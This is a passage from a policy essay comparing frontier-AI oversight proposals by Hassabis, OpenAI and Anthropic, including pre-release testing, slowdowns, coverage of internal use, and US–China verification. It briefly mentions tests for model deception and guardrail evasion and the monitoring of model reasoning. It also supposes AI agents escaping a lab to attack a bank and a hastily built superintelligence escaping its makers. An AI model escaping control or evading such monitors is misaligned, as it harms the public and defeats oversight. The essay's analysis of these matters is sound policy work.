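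Only the governance organization could constrain anyone. Its monitoring might range from self-reporting by states to inspections of large data centers. Ho and colleagues suggest that countries could enforce its standards at their own borders by restricting imports of AI from countries it had not certified, much as they already refuse flights from places that lack ICAO certification.

The collaborative could offer its technology as a reward for joining such a regime. It could also give defenders a head start, for example by using a strong model to fix security flaws in power grids before attackers had a comparable one. But attackers could probably use the same model to find flaws to exploit, so the collaborative would have to keep it secure even while sharing it widely.

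The AI Safety Project is based on CERN, but it is quite different from the laboratory Hassabis described at Davos. Its researchers would study models that the labs lent them under agreements, and the labs would keep building AGI themselves. A company could join the project and keep its commercial lead. To join Hassabis's laboratory, it would have to give up the last and most valuable part of the race, which may be why none of the four institutions matches his proposal.

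### A pause, if everyone joined

At Davos, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause to let regulation and society catch up if every other big AI company in the world were willing to pause. "I think so," he said. He added that a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be no use "unless the whole world agrees, at least on some kind of minimum standards". He said international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment" and that this would have to change.

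Advocates of AI safety applauded Hassabis online. Nonzero argued, fairly, that his answer was easy to give, since nobody expected all the other companies to agree. But he does seem to believe that slower progress would be better. The same month, he said in Semafor's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* that it "may be a good thing" if shortages of components such as memory chips held AI back.

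Hassabis insists that everyone take part in a pause because he has long feared that a moratorium would leave the outcome to whoever ignored it. He did not sign the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause. He saw some hope in there being only a few leading developers, who all knew each other.

His Davos answer contains two different conditions. One is that every country stops development, which would need something like a global treaty with inspections. The other is that every country accepts minimum standards, a much smaller task because development could continue. In July he worked on minimum standards, starting with one country.

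### The July 2026 framework

Hassabis proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the United States create a standards body like FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory organization. He had spent months briefing the Trump administration, other labs' leaders and European officials, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), and he hoped the body would be operating before the end of the year. The labs began to build their own standards body in September.

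The body would choose benchmarks and set a threshold on each. A model that met the thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", and its developer would be a "Frontier Lab". The body would encourage these labs to publish technical details of their models, protect their computer systems, vet key staff and pay for enough safety research.

At first, the labs would volunteer their models for testing "up to 30 days before release". The body would work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories to test for national security risks, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. Other tests would check for deception and attempts to get around safety guardrails. Hassabis also wants testers to check that models write out their reasoning in a form people can read. This would protect the kind of monitoring OpenAI proposes to use for its first capability limit.

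"Up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a lab could comply by handing over its model two days before launch, which is too little time to test much. A law based on the framework would need a minimum period, and perhaps a longer one for models that differ greatly from their predecessors.

The labs would help write the first tests, because they know the most about their models. The body would then develop "held-out" tests and keep them secret from the labs. Suppose a lab trains its model on a test's 500 dangerous requests until the model refuses 98 percent of them. If the model refuses only 80 percent of new dangerous requests, its failure rate on the test is a tenth of its true rate. Hassabis would also update the tests about every three months at first, so labs would have less time to learn each version.

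### Which developers are exempt?

Models below the frontier threshold would be exempt, and Hassabis gives those from startups and universities as examples. But a startup whose model met the benchmarks would not be exempt. On this point the proposal is stricter than Anthropic's June framework, which exempts smaller companies whatever their models can do. The proposal would also apply to open models, whose weights anyone can download, and to models from any country.

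However, Hassabis wants to update the thresholds as AI improves, and that could exempt dangerous models. Suppose the body sets the threshold at 80 points because models at that level can help an amateur make a biological weapon. A year later the best models score 95, and the body raises the threshold to 90 to stay focused on the frontier. A new open model that scores 85 is then exempt, although it is more capable than some models the body previously tested.

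Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months, open-source models that no government controls could have today's cyber capabilities and also pose graver threats, both biological and nuclear. Falling training costs make this more likely. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model of a given ability falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $18 million in 18 months, which many more developers could afford.

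The body could use two thresholds, a moving one that identifies the frontier labs and a fixed one for each dangerous ability. The fixed thresholds would cover the open model in the example, but they would also cover the startups and universities that Hassabis wants to leave alone, as models with dangerous abilities became cheaper to build. He would have to choose between covering every dangerous model and leaving those groups alone, and his own 18-month estimate suggests he would have to do so soon.

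### From voluntary to mandatory

Hassabis thought that once testers had shown the assessments were "effective and robust", a formal requirement "could quickly follow". A frontier model would then have to pass the assessments before its developer could offer it in the United States. This would create full power to block releases, which OpenAI's blueprint does not give CAISI.

Hassabis does not say who would decide that the tests are good enough for testing to become mandatory. If the labs help decide, any one of them could delay the mandatory stage by pointing out flaws in the tests, and the science is so young that there would always be real flaws to point out. A law could avoid this by setting a date on which testing becomes mandatory unless Congress votes to delay it.

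FINRA's history gives little reason to expect a voluntary system to become mandatory "quickly". Congress authorized self-regulatory associations of brokers in 1938, and FINRA's predecessor opened the following year, but Congress did not require every broker who deals with the public to join one until 1983. Many firms had joined long before then because members could deny outsiders the discounts they gave one another. AI labs would need a similar reason to take part. Hassabis expects them to value the prestige of being a "Frontier Lab", but a company with a famous model already has that prestige. Labs might have a stronger reason if banks and hospitals refused to buy models that had not passed the tests.

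### Who could order a slowdown?

Hassabis writes that if the situation became serious enough, the regime could extend to "coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if deemed necessary". This wording is weaker than a call for a possible mandated pause, which is how Semafor took the essay, because "coordinating" may mean only hosting the talks at which labs agree to slow down. Hassabis does not say who would decide that a slowdown was necessary or what would happen to a lab that refused.

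This would matter most in the end stage, when testing before release would miss the models that labs keep for their own research. Hassabis writes that people will need robust safeguards to control self-improving systems, but a slowdown is the only part of his framework that would clearly apply to systems used only inside a lab. Even the mandatory version would not help much, since a lab shut out of the US market could still train and use its models in-house.

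A FINRA-like body might be able to protect the labs from antitrust suits if they agreed to a slowdown. Companies that agree among themselves to hold back a product can break antitrust law. In 1975 the US Supreme Court ruled that stock exchange members could fix their commissions without breaking it, because Congress had given a federal regulator the power to supervise the rates. The labs might get the same protection, but only if Congress passed a statute putting the AI body under similar supervision.

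Self-interest could also explain the proposal. By August, Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind its planned June launch, and Google had lost senior researchers to OpenAI and Anthropic, Nolan reports. A slowdown at that point would have held back the companies ahead of Google. But Hassabis had also welcomed the idea of a pause in January, when reviewers were praising Google's models and the company was gaining users, which makes it less likely that he was only trying to catch up.

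Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) reported that when Amodei called for pacing in September, Hassabis wrote that the details needed refining but the "direction is correct". By then Hassabis was DeepMind's chair and could not have slowed Gemini's development on his own authority.

### Why start with one country?

Hassabis has not said that he has given up on the international laboratory, and the July essay does not mention it. He presents the American body as a first step, which he says the United States is well placed to take because of its economic and technical strength. His other reasons are mostly about time and politics.

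Axios' *DeepMind CEO "surprised" OpenAI moved so fast on ads* (2026) reported that in January he thought AGI was still five to ten years away. In July he wrote that it was "probably only a few short years away". The change may be smaller than it looks, since he also told the World Economic Forum in January that he stood by a 50 percent chance of AGI by the end of the decade. On either estimate, a new CERN could come too late. Governments began planning the original in the early 1950s, and its first accelerator started up in 1957.

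He also had recent evidence of what happens without agreed rules. He called the government's improvised action against Anthropic's models in June "a bit of a wake-up call" and described AI's new ability to mount cyberattacks as "warning shots". Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating its models' release with no established procedure to follow. A national standards body could establish one, which an international laboratory could not.

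Hassabis also tried diplomacy, either before proposing an American body or at the same time. At a closed lunch during the G7 summit in June, he and Amodei proposed a US-led alliance to set rules for AI. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* that the meeting produced nothing binding. An American body needs only one government's consent, and Hassabis said he was hearing "very positive" noises from the Trump administration.

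He hopes that other countries will then build shared international standards on the American ones. Three years earlier, Ho and colleagues had written that starting with a small club of like-minded countries allows faster decisions but may make it harder to enlist others later. Countries that had no part in writing the rules may see them as a way to protect American companies.

### Would China follow an American standards body?

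At Davos, Hassabis said a pause by the West alone would be no use. By that standard, a slowdown run from Washington also seems to be no use unless China slows down too, and his framework has no plan for getting China to join beyond hoping for an international consensus.

It does give Chinese companies one reason to comply. In the mandatory stage, frontier models from any country would have to pass before deployment in the US market. This is close to the aviation rule that Ho and colleagues described, and it could work on a Chinese company that wanted American customers. A company that earned its money in China could ignore the rule, and so could one that published its weights. The US government might forbid American cloud companies to host the model, but people could still download copies and use them outside the US.

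Chinese companies would also have to hand an unreleased model to testers working with the US National Laboratories, some of which design nuclear weapons. Beijing would have good reason to forbid this, just as Washington would surely not let Google submit Gemini to a Chinese military laboratory. Each country could instead test its own labs' models by common methods and publish the results, but each would need a way to check that the other had tested honestly.

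The American body could still be worth having without China. Several of the strongest models come from American labs, and a test that stops one of them from helping to make a weapon protects people whatever Chinese labs do. China's absence weakens the case for a long slowdown much more, because rivals could use the time to catch up.

### Could the body refuse its funders?

Hassabis wants the body to have substantial funding, mostly from the industry, so that it can hire excellent researchers and buy enough computing power for large tests. CAISI has struggled to do either on a government budget. But a body that depends on a few labs for money may hesitate to fail their models.

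If the body cost $300 million a year and five labs split that equally, each would pay $60 million. A lab that left after a bad result would cut the body's budget by a fifth. Few of FINRA's thousands of members could threaten to take away such a large share of its budget, even if the law allowed them to leave.

The main check Hassabis proposes is the board, which would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, according to the essay. He told Axios that independent members would be in the majority, and that he had in mind people such as winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honor. Their reputations would not depend on the labs, though some of the best-qualified candidates own shares in AI companies or have worked for them. Federal oversight would be a second check, as it is for FINRA.

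These protections would help more once the body had legal powers. During the voluntary stage, a lab could leave and withdraw its money and models, and no board could prevent that. Congress could make the fee compulsory from the start, even while testing remained voluntary, and collect it before the body tested anything, so that a lab that failed a test couldn't withhold the fee. The body would still rely on the labs for expertise.

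*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, which the Council on Foreign Relations published nine days after the essay, argued that a FINRA-style regulator's success would depend on design choices people were making then. For Hassabis's version, the most important choices are probably who appoints the board and whether a lab can stop paying.

### Hassabis and Google

Google has not asked governments for as much as Hassabis has. In June 2023, a month after Altman proposed a licensing agency, Google told the Commerce Department that it would prefer a central body such as NIST advising existing regulators to a new "Department of AI". A month later, three DeepMind researchers co-authored a paper that discussed international inspections of data centers.

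In March 2025 Google answered the same White House request for ideas as OpenAI. It asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models and for export controls that burden American cloud companies less. It also argued that developers should not be responsible when somebody else misuses their models. Google did not ask in either submission for a body that could keep a model off the market.

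Both documents are older than Hassabis's framework, so Google's position may have changed since. The two positions also overlap. A company that dislikes fifty sets of state rules would welcome a single federal standard, and Google DeepMind's agreement in May 2026 to let CAISI test its models resembles the voluntary first stage of Hassabis's plan. That stage would mostly formalize what Google already does, but the veto and the slowdown could constrain the company. Hassabis has said much more about those two measures publicly than Pichai has.

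Hassabis published the framework on his own Substack, and Axios called it a "personal manifesto", although he signed it with his DeepMind title. A slowdown would need the support of Pichai and the rest of Alphabet's management. Alphabet is an ordinary public company, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations. Jeff Dean, who left his post as Google's chief scientist in August to start a company, told the *New York Times* that working outside a public company left room for decisions that were not purely in the company's financial interest, according to Nolan. Dean was explaining his own venture, but delaying Gemini for safety would be a decision of that kind.

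Google also did not sign the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), a voluntary declaration that the French president's office published in November. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* lists ten companies that signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Google does not appear to have explained its absence. It may have preferred not to sign without the US government, which did not sign either, but Microsoft signed even though it also does a great deal of business with Washington.

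*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a French safety group complained that the declaration was too weak. Signing would therefore have committed Google to little, and its absence should not be given too much weight. Still, Hassabis wants American rules to grow into international ones, and his company passed up an easy chance to support an international effort that its two main rivals had joined. The declaration remains open to new signatories.

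## What would happen to the same dangerous model under each plan?

The plans are easier to compare when each is applied to the same model. The following example, including both companies, is invented.

Alder is a hypothetical American frontier lab that earns $5 billion a year from AI. It has just trained a model with 5×10²⁶ operations, which clears every numerical threshold in the plans. We assume it also clears the thresholds that OpenAI and Hassabis left for others to set. Alder asked amateurs to attack 40 simulated company networks with the model's help. They broke into 24, even with the model's safeguards on, compared with two using Alder's previous model.

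Alder wants to release the new model in 30 days. Outside testers would need 45 days to confirm the result and find out whether stronger safeguards fix the problem. Birch, another American lab, has an equally capable model and will release it in 40 days.

### Case one: a release with a rival close behind

Under OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint, CAISI would test the model, and Congress would set the deadline. If Congress chose 30 days and CAISI needed 45, Alder could release the model on day 30 without penalty. It could then sell the model to banks and hospitals, but not to federal agencies until CAISI had finished, because OpenAI also wants those agencies to stop using frontier systems that have not had a recognized safety evaluation.

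The outcome could easily be the same even if CAISI finished on time, because CAISI would have no pass mark to apply and Alder would still make the decision. A written warning from government scientists would help anyone who later sued Alder over an attack, which gives the company a reason to listen. But Khan points out that OpenAI ties liability to severe harms, while most liability law depends on how carefully the company behaved. Under OpenAI's plan, Alder might not be liable for an attack that did moderate damage to thousands of small firms.

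Hassabis's standards body would get the model up to 30 days before release. During the voluntary stage, Alder could release it on day 30 whatever the testers had found. In the mandatory stage, Alder would need a pass, so an unfinished test would presumably keep the model off the US market until at least day 45. Hassabis doesn't say this, and a lab might argue that the body had used up its time. He also doesn't say what score counts as a pass, so the standards body would decide whether 24 networks out of 40 was too many.

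The rule for a missed deadline probably matters more than the length of the test, because it determines who bears the consequences when testers are slow. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the public bears the risk of an untested model, and a lab in a hurry has little reason to want CAISI to hire more people. In the mandatory stage of Hassabis's plan, the lab loses sales each day that testing runs late. The labs would also fund the testing body, so they would have a good reason to give it enough money.

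Anthropic's June framework sets no fixed testing period before release. Alder itself would test the model and publish the results in a system card at release. An independent evaluator would review Alder's risk report, but those reports are due only every six months, so the review could come long after the launch. However, the framework counts giving the evaluator too little time as a violation, so an agency could penalize Alder for a rushed evaluation, which Alder could benefit from under OpenAI's plan.

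The agency would have more trouble acting on the test results themselves. It would need a finding, from Alder or the evaluator, that the model posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards. Anthropic recommends defining catastrophe much as California's SB 53 does, which sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Breaking into 24 simulated networks doesn't meet that definition, so somebody would have to estimate how likely such attacks are to add up to a catastrophe. Alder would make the first estimate, and it could avoid giving the agency grounds to punish it by calling the risk "moderate" rather than "significant", unless the evaluator disagreed.

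Even with that finding, the agency could fine Alder or ban its future releases, but it could restrict the model already on sale only in extreme cases. Anthropic wants fines for paperwork failures, such as skipping a required evaluation, to scale with global revenue, but it gives no rate and does not say how large the fine for a dangerous release should be. If that fine were 1 percent of annual revenue, Alder would pay $50 million. If launching before Birch raised Alder's revenue by a tenth for one quarter, it would bring in an extra $125 million, leaving Alder $75 million ahead after the fine. A ban on future models would deter Alder much more, because a lab that cannot release its next model soon falls behind the frontier.

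OpenAI's 2023 international authority would test the model against safety standards, though OpenAI did not say who would write them, how long testing could take or what the penalties would be. The authority could also restrict "degrees of deployment", which would be useful for a model that helps hackers. For example, it might let software companies use the model for three months to fix flaws in their own software before anyone else got access. OpenAI's suggested yearly limit on capability growth might have stopped Alder even earlier, since going from two networks to 24 is a very large jump. That would depend on how the limit measured capability.

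### What could Birch do?

Suppose Alder decides on its own to hold the model back until day 90. Under OpenAI's blueprint, Birch could submit its model on day 10, wait its own 30 days and launch on day 40 as planned. Criminals would then use Birch's model, so Alder would lose customers without protecting many people.

CAISI's findings about Alder's model would not bind Birch. Anthropic's framework comes closer to binding Birch, because the agency would have to hold all equally capable models to the same standards. But in the version where the agency can't rely on its own risk assessment, it would depend on the conclusions of each company's documents and evaluator. If Alder's evaluator called the risk significant and Birch's called it tolerable, the agency could act only against Alder.

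In Hassabis's mandatory stage, Birch would have to pass the same assessment as Alder. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if testers found major risks, according to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026). Here that could mean asking Birch to postpone its launch because of what testers had found in Alder's model, but Birch might refuse. The 2023 authority would avoid this problem by covering every project above its threshold, at least in countries that accepted its inspections.

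A law could deal with Birch more simply. Once testers confirmed a dangerous ability in one model, the law could make every lab with a model at the same level wait for its own test. Alder would then have less to fear from reporting its results honestly, because its closest competitor would have to wait too.

### Case two: the model never leaves the lab

Now suppose Alder cancels the release and instead runs thousands of copies of the model on its own computers to design experiments and write code for a more capable successor.

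A lab could get into this position by being careful. Anthropic, for example, has paused general releases of new frontier models (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026), but it waits only 14 days before using a new model for capabilities research. From day 15, a lab following both commitments could keep a model from the public and still use it to build the next one.

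Several of the rules in case one would not apply, because only a release triggers them:

- CAISI's compulsory evaluation under OpenAI's blueprint, which comes before "public release".
- The system card in Anthropic's framework, which a developer owes when it offers a model for general access.
- The review in Hassabis's voluntary stage, and the later requirement to pass before entering the US market.

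Hassabis's plan has the largest gap. His body would identify frontier models by their benchmark scores, but it can't score a model that nobody has shown it, so it might not learn that Alder's model existed. The plan would also give Alder a reason to keep the model in-house, because it would avoid the tests if it didn't sell the model. For most companies today, that wouldn't be worth the lost sales, but keeping a model in-house becomes more attractive as the model becomes more valuable for research.

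Under OpenAI's blueprint, periodic outside assessments would catch the model, and Alder would also have to protect the unreleased weights from theft. But CAISI could only warn policymakers, not make Alder stop.

Anthropic's June framework might go further. Its risk reports and independent evaluator would cover Alder's internal model. The agency can act when a company's models pose a significant risk "as deployed", and in extreme cases it can restrict their use. Elsewhere, Anthropic counts use inside the company as deployment, so the agency could argue that it had the power to limit Alder's use of the model in research. Alder's lawyers would answer that the section is about blocking releases, and they might well win. Congress could settle the matter by adding "including internal use".

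Even if the agency won, it might be too late. In the earlier example of a lab that speeds up with each generation, the next three models took 80, 64 and 51 days. If Alder published a risk report on the day it finished the current model, it would finish two successors within 144 days and be 13 days from finishing a third when the next report came due. Anthropic says more frequent reports may be necessary if progress accelerates. OpenAI does not say how often its periodic assessments would happen.

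The authority OpenAI proposed in 2023 handles this case best. It would cover any large enough "effort", so it could inspect Alder's project even if Alder never sold anything. Its yearly limit on capability growth would also apply to the successor. Although this was OpenAI's first and vaguest plan, it covers the end stage more directly than the detailed plans that OpenAI, Anthropic and Hassabis published three years later.

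### What the November proposals change

Amodei's waiting period starts when training ends, so it would apply whether or not Alder released the model. For the first 60 to 90 days, Alder could use only older models for its capabilities research. That is enough time for the 45 days of outside testing, which could not be finished within a 30-day release deadline. If the testers confirmed the result, the agency could extend the wait, and under Amodei's other principles the government could block internal use of the model or the training of its successor. Anthropic's voluntary wait is 14 days, less than a third of the time the testers need.

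The wording of Anthropic's voluntary commitment, which Häggström quotes, shows what a law would have to define. Anthropic promises not to apply a new model "to research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". This sensibly allows safety research, but safety research is hard to separate from capabilities research. For example, researchers developed training from human feedback partly to make models safer, and it also made them far more useful. A law would also have to define when training ends, because labs keep adjusting a model for months, and a nearly finished version may be almost as good at research as the final one.

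The commitment also covers only what Anthropic does with its own model. If a law copied that wording, Alder could release its model on day 10, and Birch could buy access and use it for research while Alder was still waiting. The law would need to stop every frontier lab from using the model this way.

In case one, the waiting period would not delay the sale. To stop it, the government would have to use Amodei's principle on testing, which would let officials block a commercial release. Under his plan, Alder could still be sued if somebody was hurt, even if it had followed the rules.

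OpenAI's capability thresholds would also cover case two, because Alder would have to prove its safeguards before building a successor that crossed a threshold. According to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other tests to judge when a model had reached a threshold. OpenAI also argued that common rules would show each lab more clearly what its rivals had to do, and Alder needs to know this about Birch.

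However, the first threshold might not address case one, because it concerns how well people can monitor what a model does. If Alder's model reasons in plain English and never hides anything from its developers, it would pass a monitoring test, but it would still be dangerous to sell because it helps amateurs break into companies.

### The plans side by side

In the table, "not stated" marks points that the company or its leader left open.

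| Plan | Tester | Deadline | Final decision | Covers internal use? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2023 | International authority | Not stated | The authority, which can restrict deployment | Yes, any effort above the threshold | Not stated |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | CAISI | Set by Congress, length not stated; the lab may release if CAISI is late | The lab | Outside assessments only, with no power to stop it | Consequences for breaking reporting and safety duties, size not stated; none for releasing against CAISI's advice |
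| Anthropic, June 2026 | The lab and an independent evaluator | None before release; risk reports every six months | An agency, or a court if Congress prefers | Reports and evaluation; power to restrict it is unclear | Fines, a ban on further models, or limits on current ones |
| Hassabis, July 2026 | Standards body with federal agencies | Up to 30 days; result of a late test not stated | The lab at first, later the standards body | Only through a possible slowdown | Loss of the US market in the mandatory stage; otherwise not stated |
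| Amodei, November 2026 | Government agencies or licensed organizations, with embedded evaluators | 60 to 90 days before use in research, which an agency can extend | The government | Yes, and training too | The government can block the model, and lawsuits remain possible |
| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | Not stated | Before each capability threshold | Not stated | Yes | Not stated |

### Who has the last word?

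The three companies agree that outsiders should test a model like Alder's and that the United States should take the lead. Amodei's plan, and Hassabis's in its mandatory stage, would create bodies that can limit access to systems judged too dangerous. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) credited all three leaders with proposing such bodies, which overstates what OpenAI asked for in June, when it said CAISI should not block anything. Constantin more accurately described the main disagreement as being over how much power Washington should hold.

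In case one, what happens on day 30 depends on that disagreement. OpenAI's blueprint lets Alder release the model. Anthropic's June framework also lets Alder release it, but Alder may face an agency or a judge afterwards. Hassabis's mandatory stage makes Alder wait until the model passes.

Alder might face more restrictions under OpenAI's blueprint than the table suggests, because officials could still intervene without CAISI. Axios reports that officials improvised regulation twice in the summer of 2026 because they feared cyberattacks, the second time over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A published warning from CAISI would give them a good reason to intervene again.

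Congress could also combine parts of these plans. If it adopted Hassabis's requirement that models pass tests before release and OpenAI's assessments of internal models, neither Alder nor Birch could launch before testing was complete, and CAISI would eventually find out about the model in case two. But nobody could stop Alder from using that model to build a successor unless Congress also created the power over training and internal use that Amodei asked for in November.

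## Which countries would take part, and what about China?

An American law could hold back both Alder and Birch, but not a lab in China. Companies and governments have suggested three ways to deal with this. The widest is a United Nations body that every country could join. A narrower one is a coalition, led by the United States, that would admit other countries once they accepted its rules. The narrowest is a direct arrangement between the United States and China. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes these two countries' companies as far and away the leaders in frontier AI.

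### Which design does each lab favor?

Anthropic leans most clearly toward the coalition. Amodei has proposed one made up of democracies, a plan that The Decoder, a trade publication, called "Cold War logic in AI clothing". In a paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic wrote that democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI, and that America's task now is largely to avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

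But Anthropic also accepts that a real slowdown needs China. In June it published a report on AI systems that build their successors, arguing that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing AI development. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic made this conditional on well-resourced labs in several countries stopping together, with verification, which in practice requires both the United States and China to take part. Coordination with authoritarian governments is the last of the three steps in Amodei's September plan.

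OpenAI started with the broadest proposal, a 2023 plan for an authority that would have covered any large enough project anywhere. It now wants the United States to lead, but with China included. The evidence that it wants China included is fairly thin, because it comes mainly from what Lehane told reporters in May.

Hassabis wants an American standards body first and a global arrangement eventually. VandeHei and Allen report that on November 30 he endorsed a call by Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI. His endorsement is stronger evidence of his own hopes than of Google's policy.

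None of the three has made a two-country deal its main proposal. Governments have done more about that one than the labs have.

### Why slowing down alone is hard

Suppose the United States and China can each either slow AI development or race. The scores here are invented, and higher scores are better for the country. If both slow down, safety research has time to catch up and each scores 3. If both race, they run a high risk of losing control of AI and each scores 1. If only one races, it gains a dominant position and scores 4, while the other scores 0.

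| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US slows** | US 3, China 3 | US 0, China 4 |
| **US races** | US 4, China 0 | US 1, China 1 |

Whatever China does, the United States scores one point more by racing, and the same goes for China. So both race and each scores 1, though each would have scored 3 if neither had raced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The payoff of 4 for racing alone is questionable, because it assumes that the winner can control what it has built. If leaders believed that a superintelligence built in a hurry would probably escape its makers' control, racing alone might be worth only 2. Each country would then prefer to slow down as long as it expected the other to do the same. Convincing both governments that the danger is real might therefore help as much as anything written into a treaty.

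Verification also changes the scores. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat early with probability *p*, and the other country then starts racing too. Cheating scores 4 if nobody notices and 1 if the inspectors catch it, which averages 4 − 3*p*. Complying scores 3, so it beats cheating whenever *p* is above one third. Inspections that are far from perfect can therefore sustain an agreement, but they can't start one, because a country that expects the other to cheat from the first day still does better by racing.

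If the United States has a large lead in chips, it can slow down alone for a while and stay ahead, so its score for that outcome rises from 0 to 2. China's score for racing alone falls from 4 to 3, because it would mostly be catching up. But China's score for a joint slowdown also falls, from 3 to 2, because the slowdown would keep it in second place.

| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
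| **US slows** | US 3, China 2 | US 2, China 3 |
| **US races** | US 4, China 0 | US 1, China 1 |

China still does better by racing, whether or not the United States slows down. But if China races, the United States now does better by slowing down (a payoff of 2 rather than 1). This is roughly what Amodei has in mind when he asks democracies to pace themselves before there is an agreement with China, and it works only while their lead lasts.

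For China to slow down too, its scores would have to change. If the United States resumed racing whenever inspectors caught China cheating, China's average score would be 3 − 2*p* for cheating, where *p* is the chance of being caught, and 2 for complying. Inspectors would then have to catch at least half of all cheating, up from a third. Beijing would also have to believe the threat, and it has less reason to while the United States can safely slow down alone.

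The United States could offer China benefits for complying, such as access to American models, which China would lose by cheating. If those benefits were worth half a point, the detection rate needed to keep China in the agreement would drop to a quarter. The exact figures are arbitrary, but the direction probably holds in reality. A chip lead makes a slowdown safer for Washington but less attractive to Beijing, so the larger the lead, the more an agreement depends on good inspections or concessions.

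### What could inspectors check?

Nobody has yet built an inspection system to verify a slowdown in AI development. According to the Fudan researchers, Anthropic acknowledges that AI is harder to verify than nuclear weapons. They add that no common standard or independent verification body exists, so a company can announce a slowdown and keep developing AI internally.

**Counting chips** and checking them against sales records is the most obvious place to start. Inspectors would miss smuggled chips, and a count limited to China would also miss chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, for example in Malaysia. Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department took until November 2026 to replace an old licensing rule it had stopped enforcing, and that billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips meanwhile flowed to data centers used by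 Chinese AI companies. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, $3 billion buys 100,000 chips, as many as in the data center in the earlier accounting example.

The count also relies on the manufacturer's cooperation. Washington can ask Nvidia for its records, but only Beijing can open those of Chinese chipmakers.

**Inspecting data centers** would show what the chips are doing. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy and in constant communication for weeks, which should be visible in a site's power use, wiring and logs. Inspectors would have more trouble detecting a run split among many small sites, and they would learn little about better algorithms, which leave no physical trace. Some sites would also stay closed to inspectors. In May 2026 the US Defense Department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to run their AI on its classified networks. The US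 would hardly let Chinese inspectors into the buildings that house those networks, and China would presumably keep its own military sites closed too.

**Embedded evaluators** could read a lab's research plans, which the other methods can't reveal, but they would miss a second team working in a different building. They would also be a security risk, because they could take what they learned about a lab's training methods back to their own country. Anthropic seems very unlikely to admit an employee of the Chinese state. Evaluators from countries that both sides trust would be more acceptable, if the two sides could agree on any.

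Anthropic has cited the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as a sign that verification between rivals is possible. Under that treaty, American inspectors were stationed for years outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, while Soviet inspectors monitored a plant in Utah. This is an encouraging precedent for hosting inspectors from a hostile power. But those inspectors only had to check whether anything leaving the gate was large enough to be a banned missile, whereas a finished AI model can be sent out over a network.

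The methods would work better together. If each of the three had an independent 30 percent chance of catching a given violation, the chance that at least one would catch it would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. That is more than the 50 percent required in the example with a chip lead. But the failures would not be independent. A secret site full of Chinese-made chips, with its own staff, would escape the chip count, the inspectors and the evaluators. Finding it would depend on satellites and spies, as it has with undeclared nuclear sites.

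The Fudan researchers also point out that several generations of models would be released while diplomats negotiated. A treaty written around one generation's abilities would therefore be out of date when it took effect. Governments could reduce the problem by agreeing on inspections first and limits later, because methods of counting chips and reading logs should go out of date more slowly than a definition of a dangerous model.

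### What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

The two governments have begun to talk, though about much less than this. When Trump visited Beijing in May, he and Xi Jinping agreed to hold an official dialogue on AI. China's foreign ministry said that the two countries, as leading AI powers, needed to work together to develop the technology and improve its governance, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

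Xi's state visit to Washington in September produced a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where China's State Council wrote "AI". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the White House had said the leaders agreed to use the American term. The Chinese text suggests that Beijing saw the agreement differently.

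The most obvious use for the channel would be to prevent a misunderstanding. If a swarm of AI agents escaped from an American lab and attacked a Chinese bank, the US government could tell China it was an accident before anyone took it for an act of war. The lab would first have to notice the escape and quickly tell the US government, so the channel depends on the kind of incident-reporting duty that OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked Congress for.

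The channel does not require either country to slow down. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. In *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, Wu (2026) of the Associated Press likewise found no major breakthroughs, though some experts told her the working groups mattered because they could keep problems from escalating.

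Before Trump and Xi's next meeting, in Shenzhen on November 19, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he hoped the two countries would exchange their norms for testing large models, Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reported. After the meeting, he instead told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

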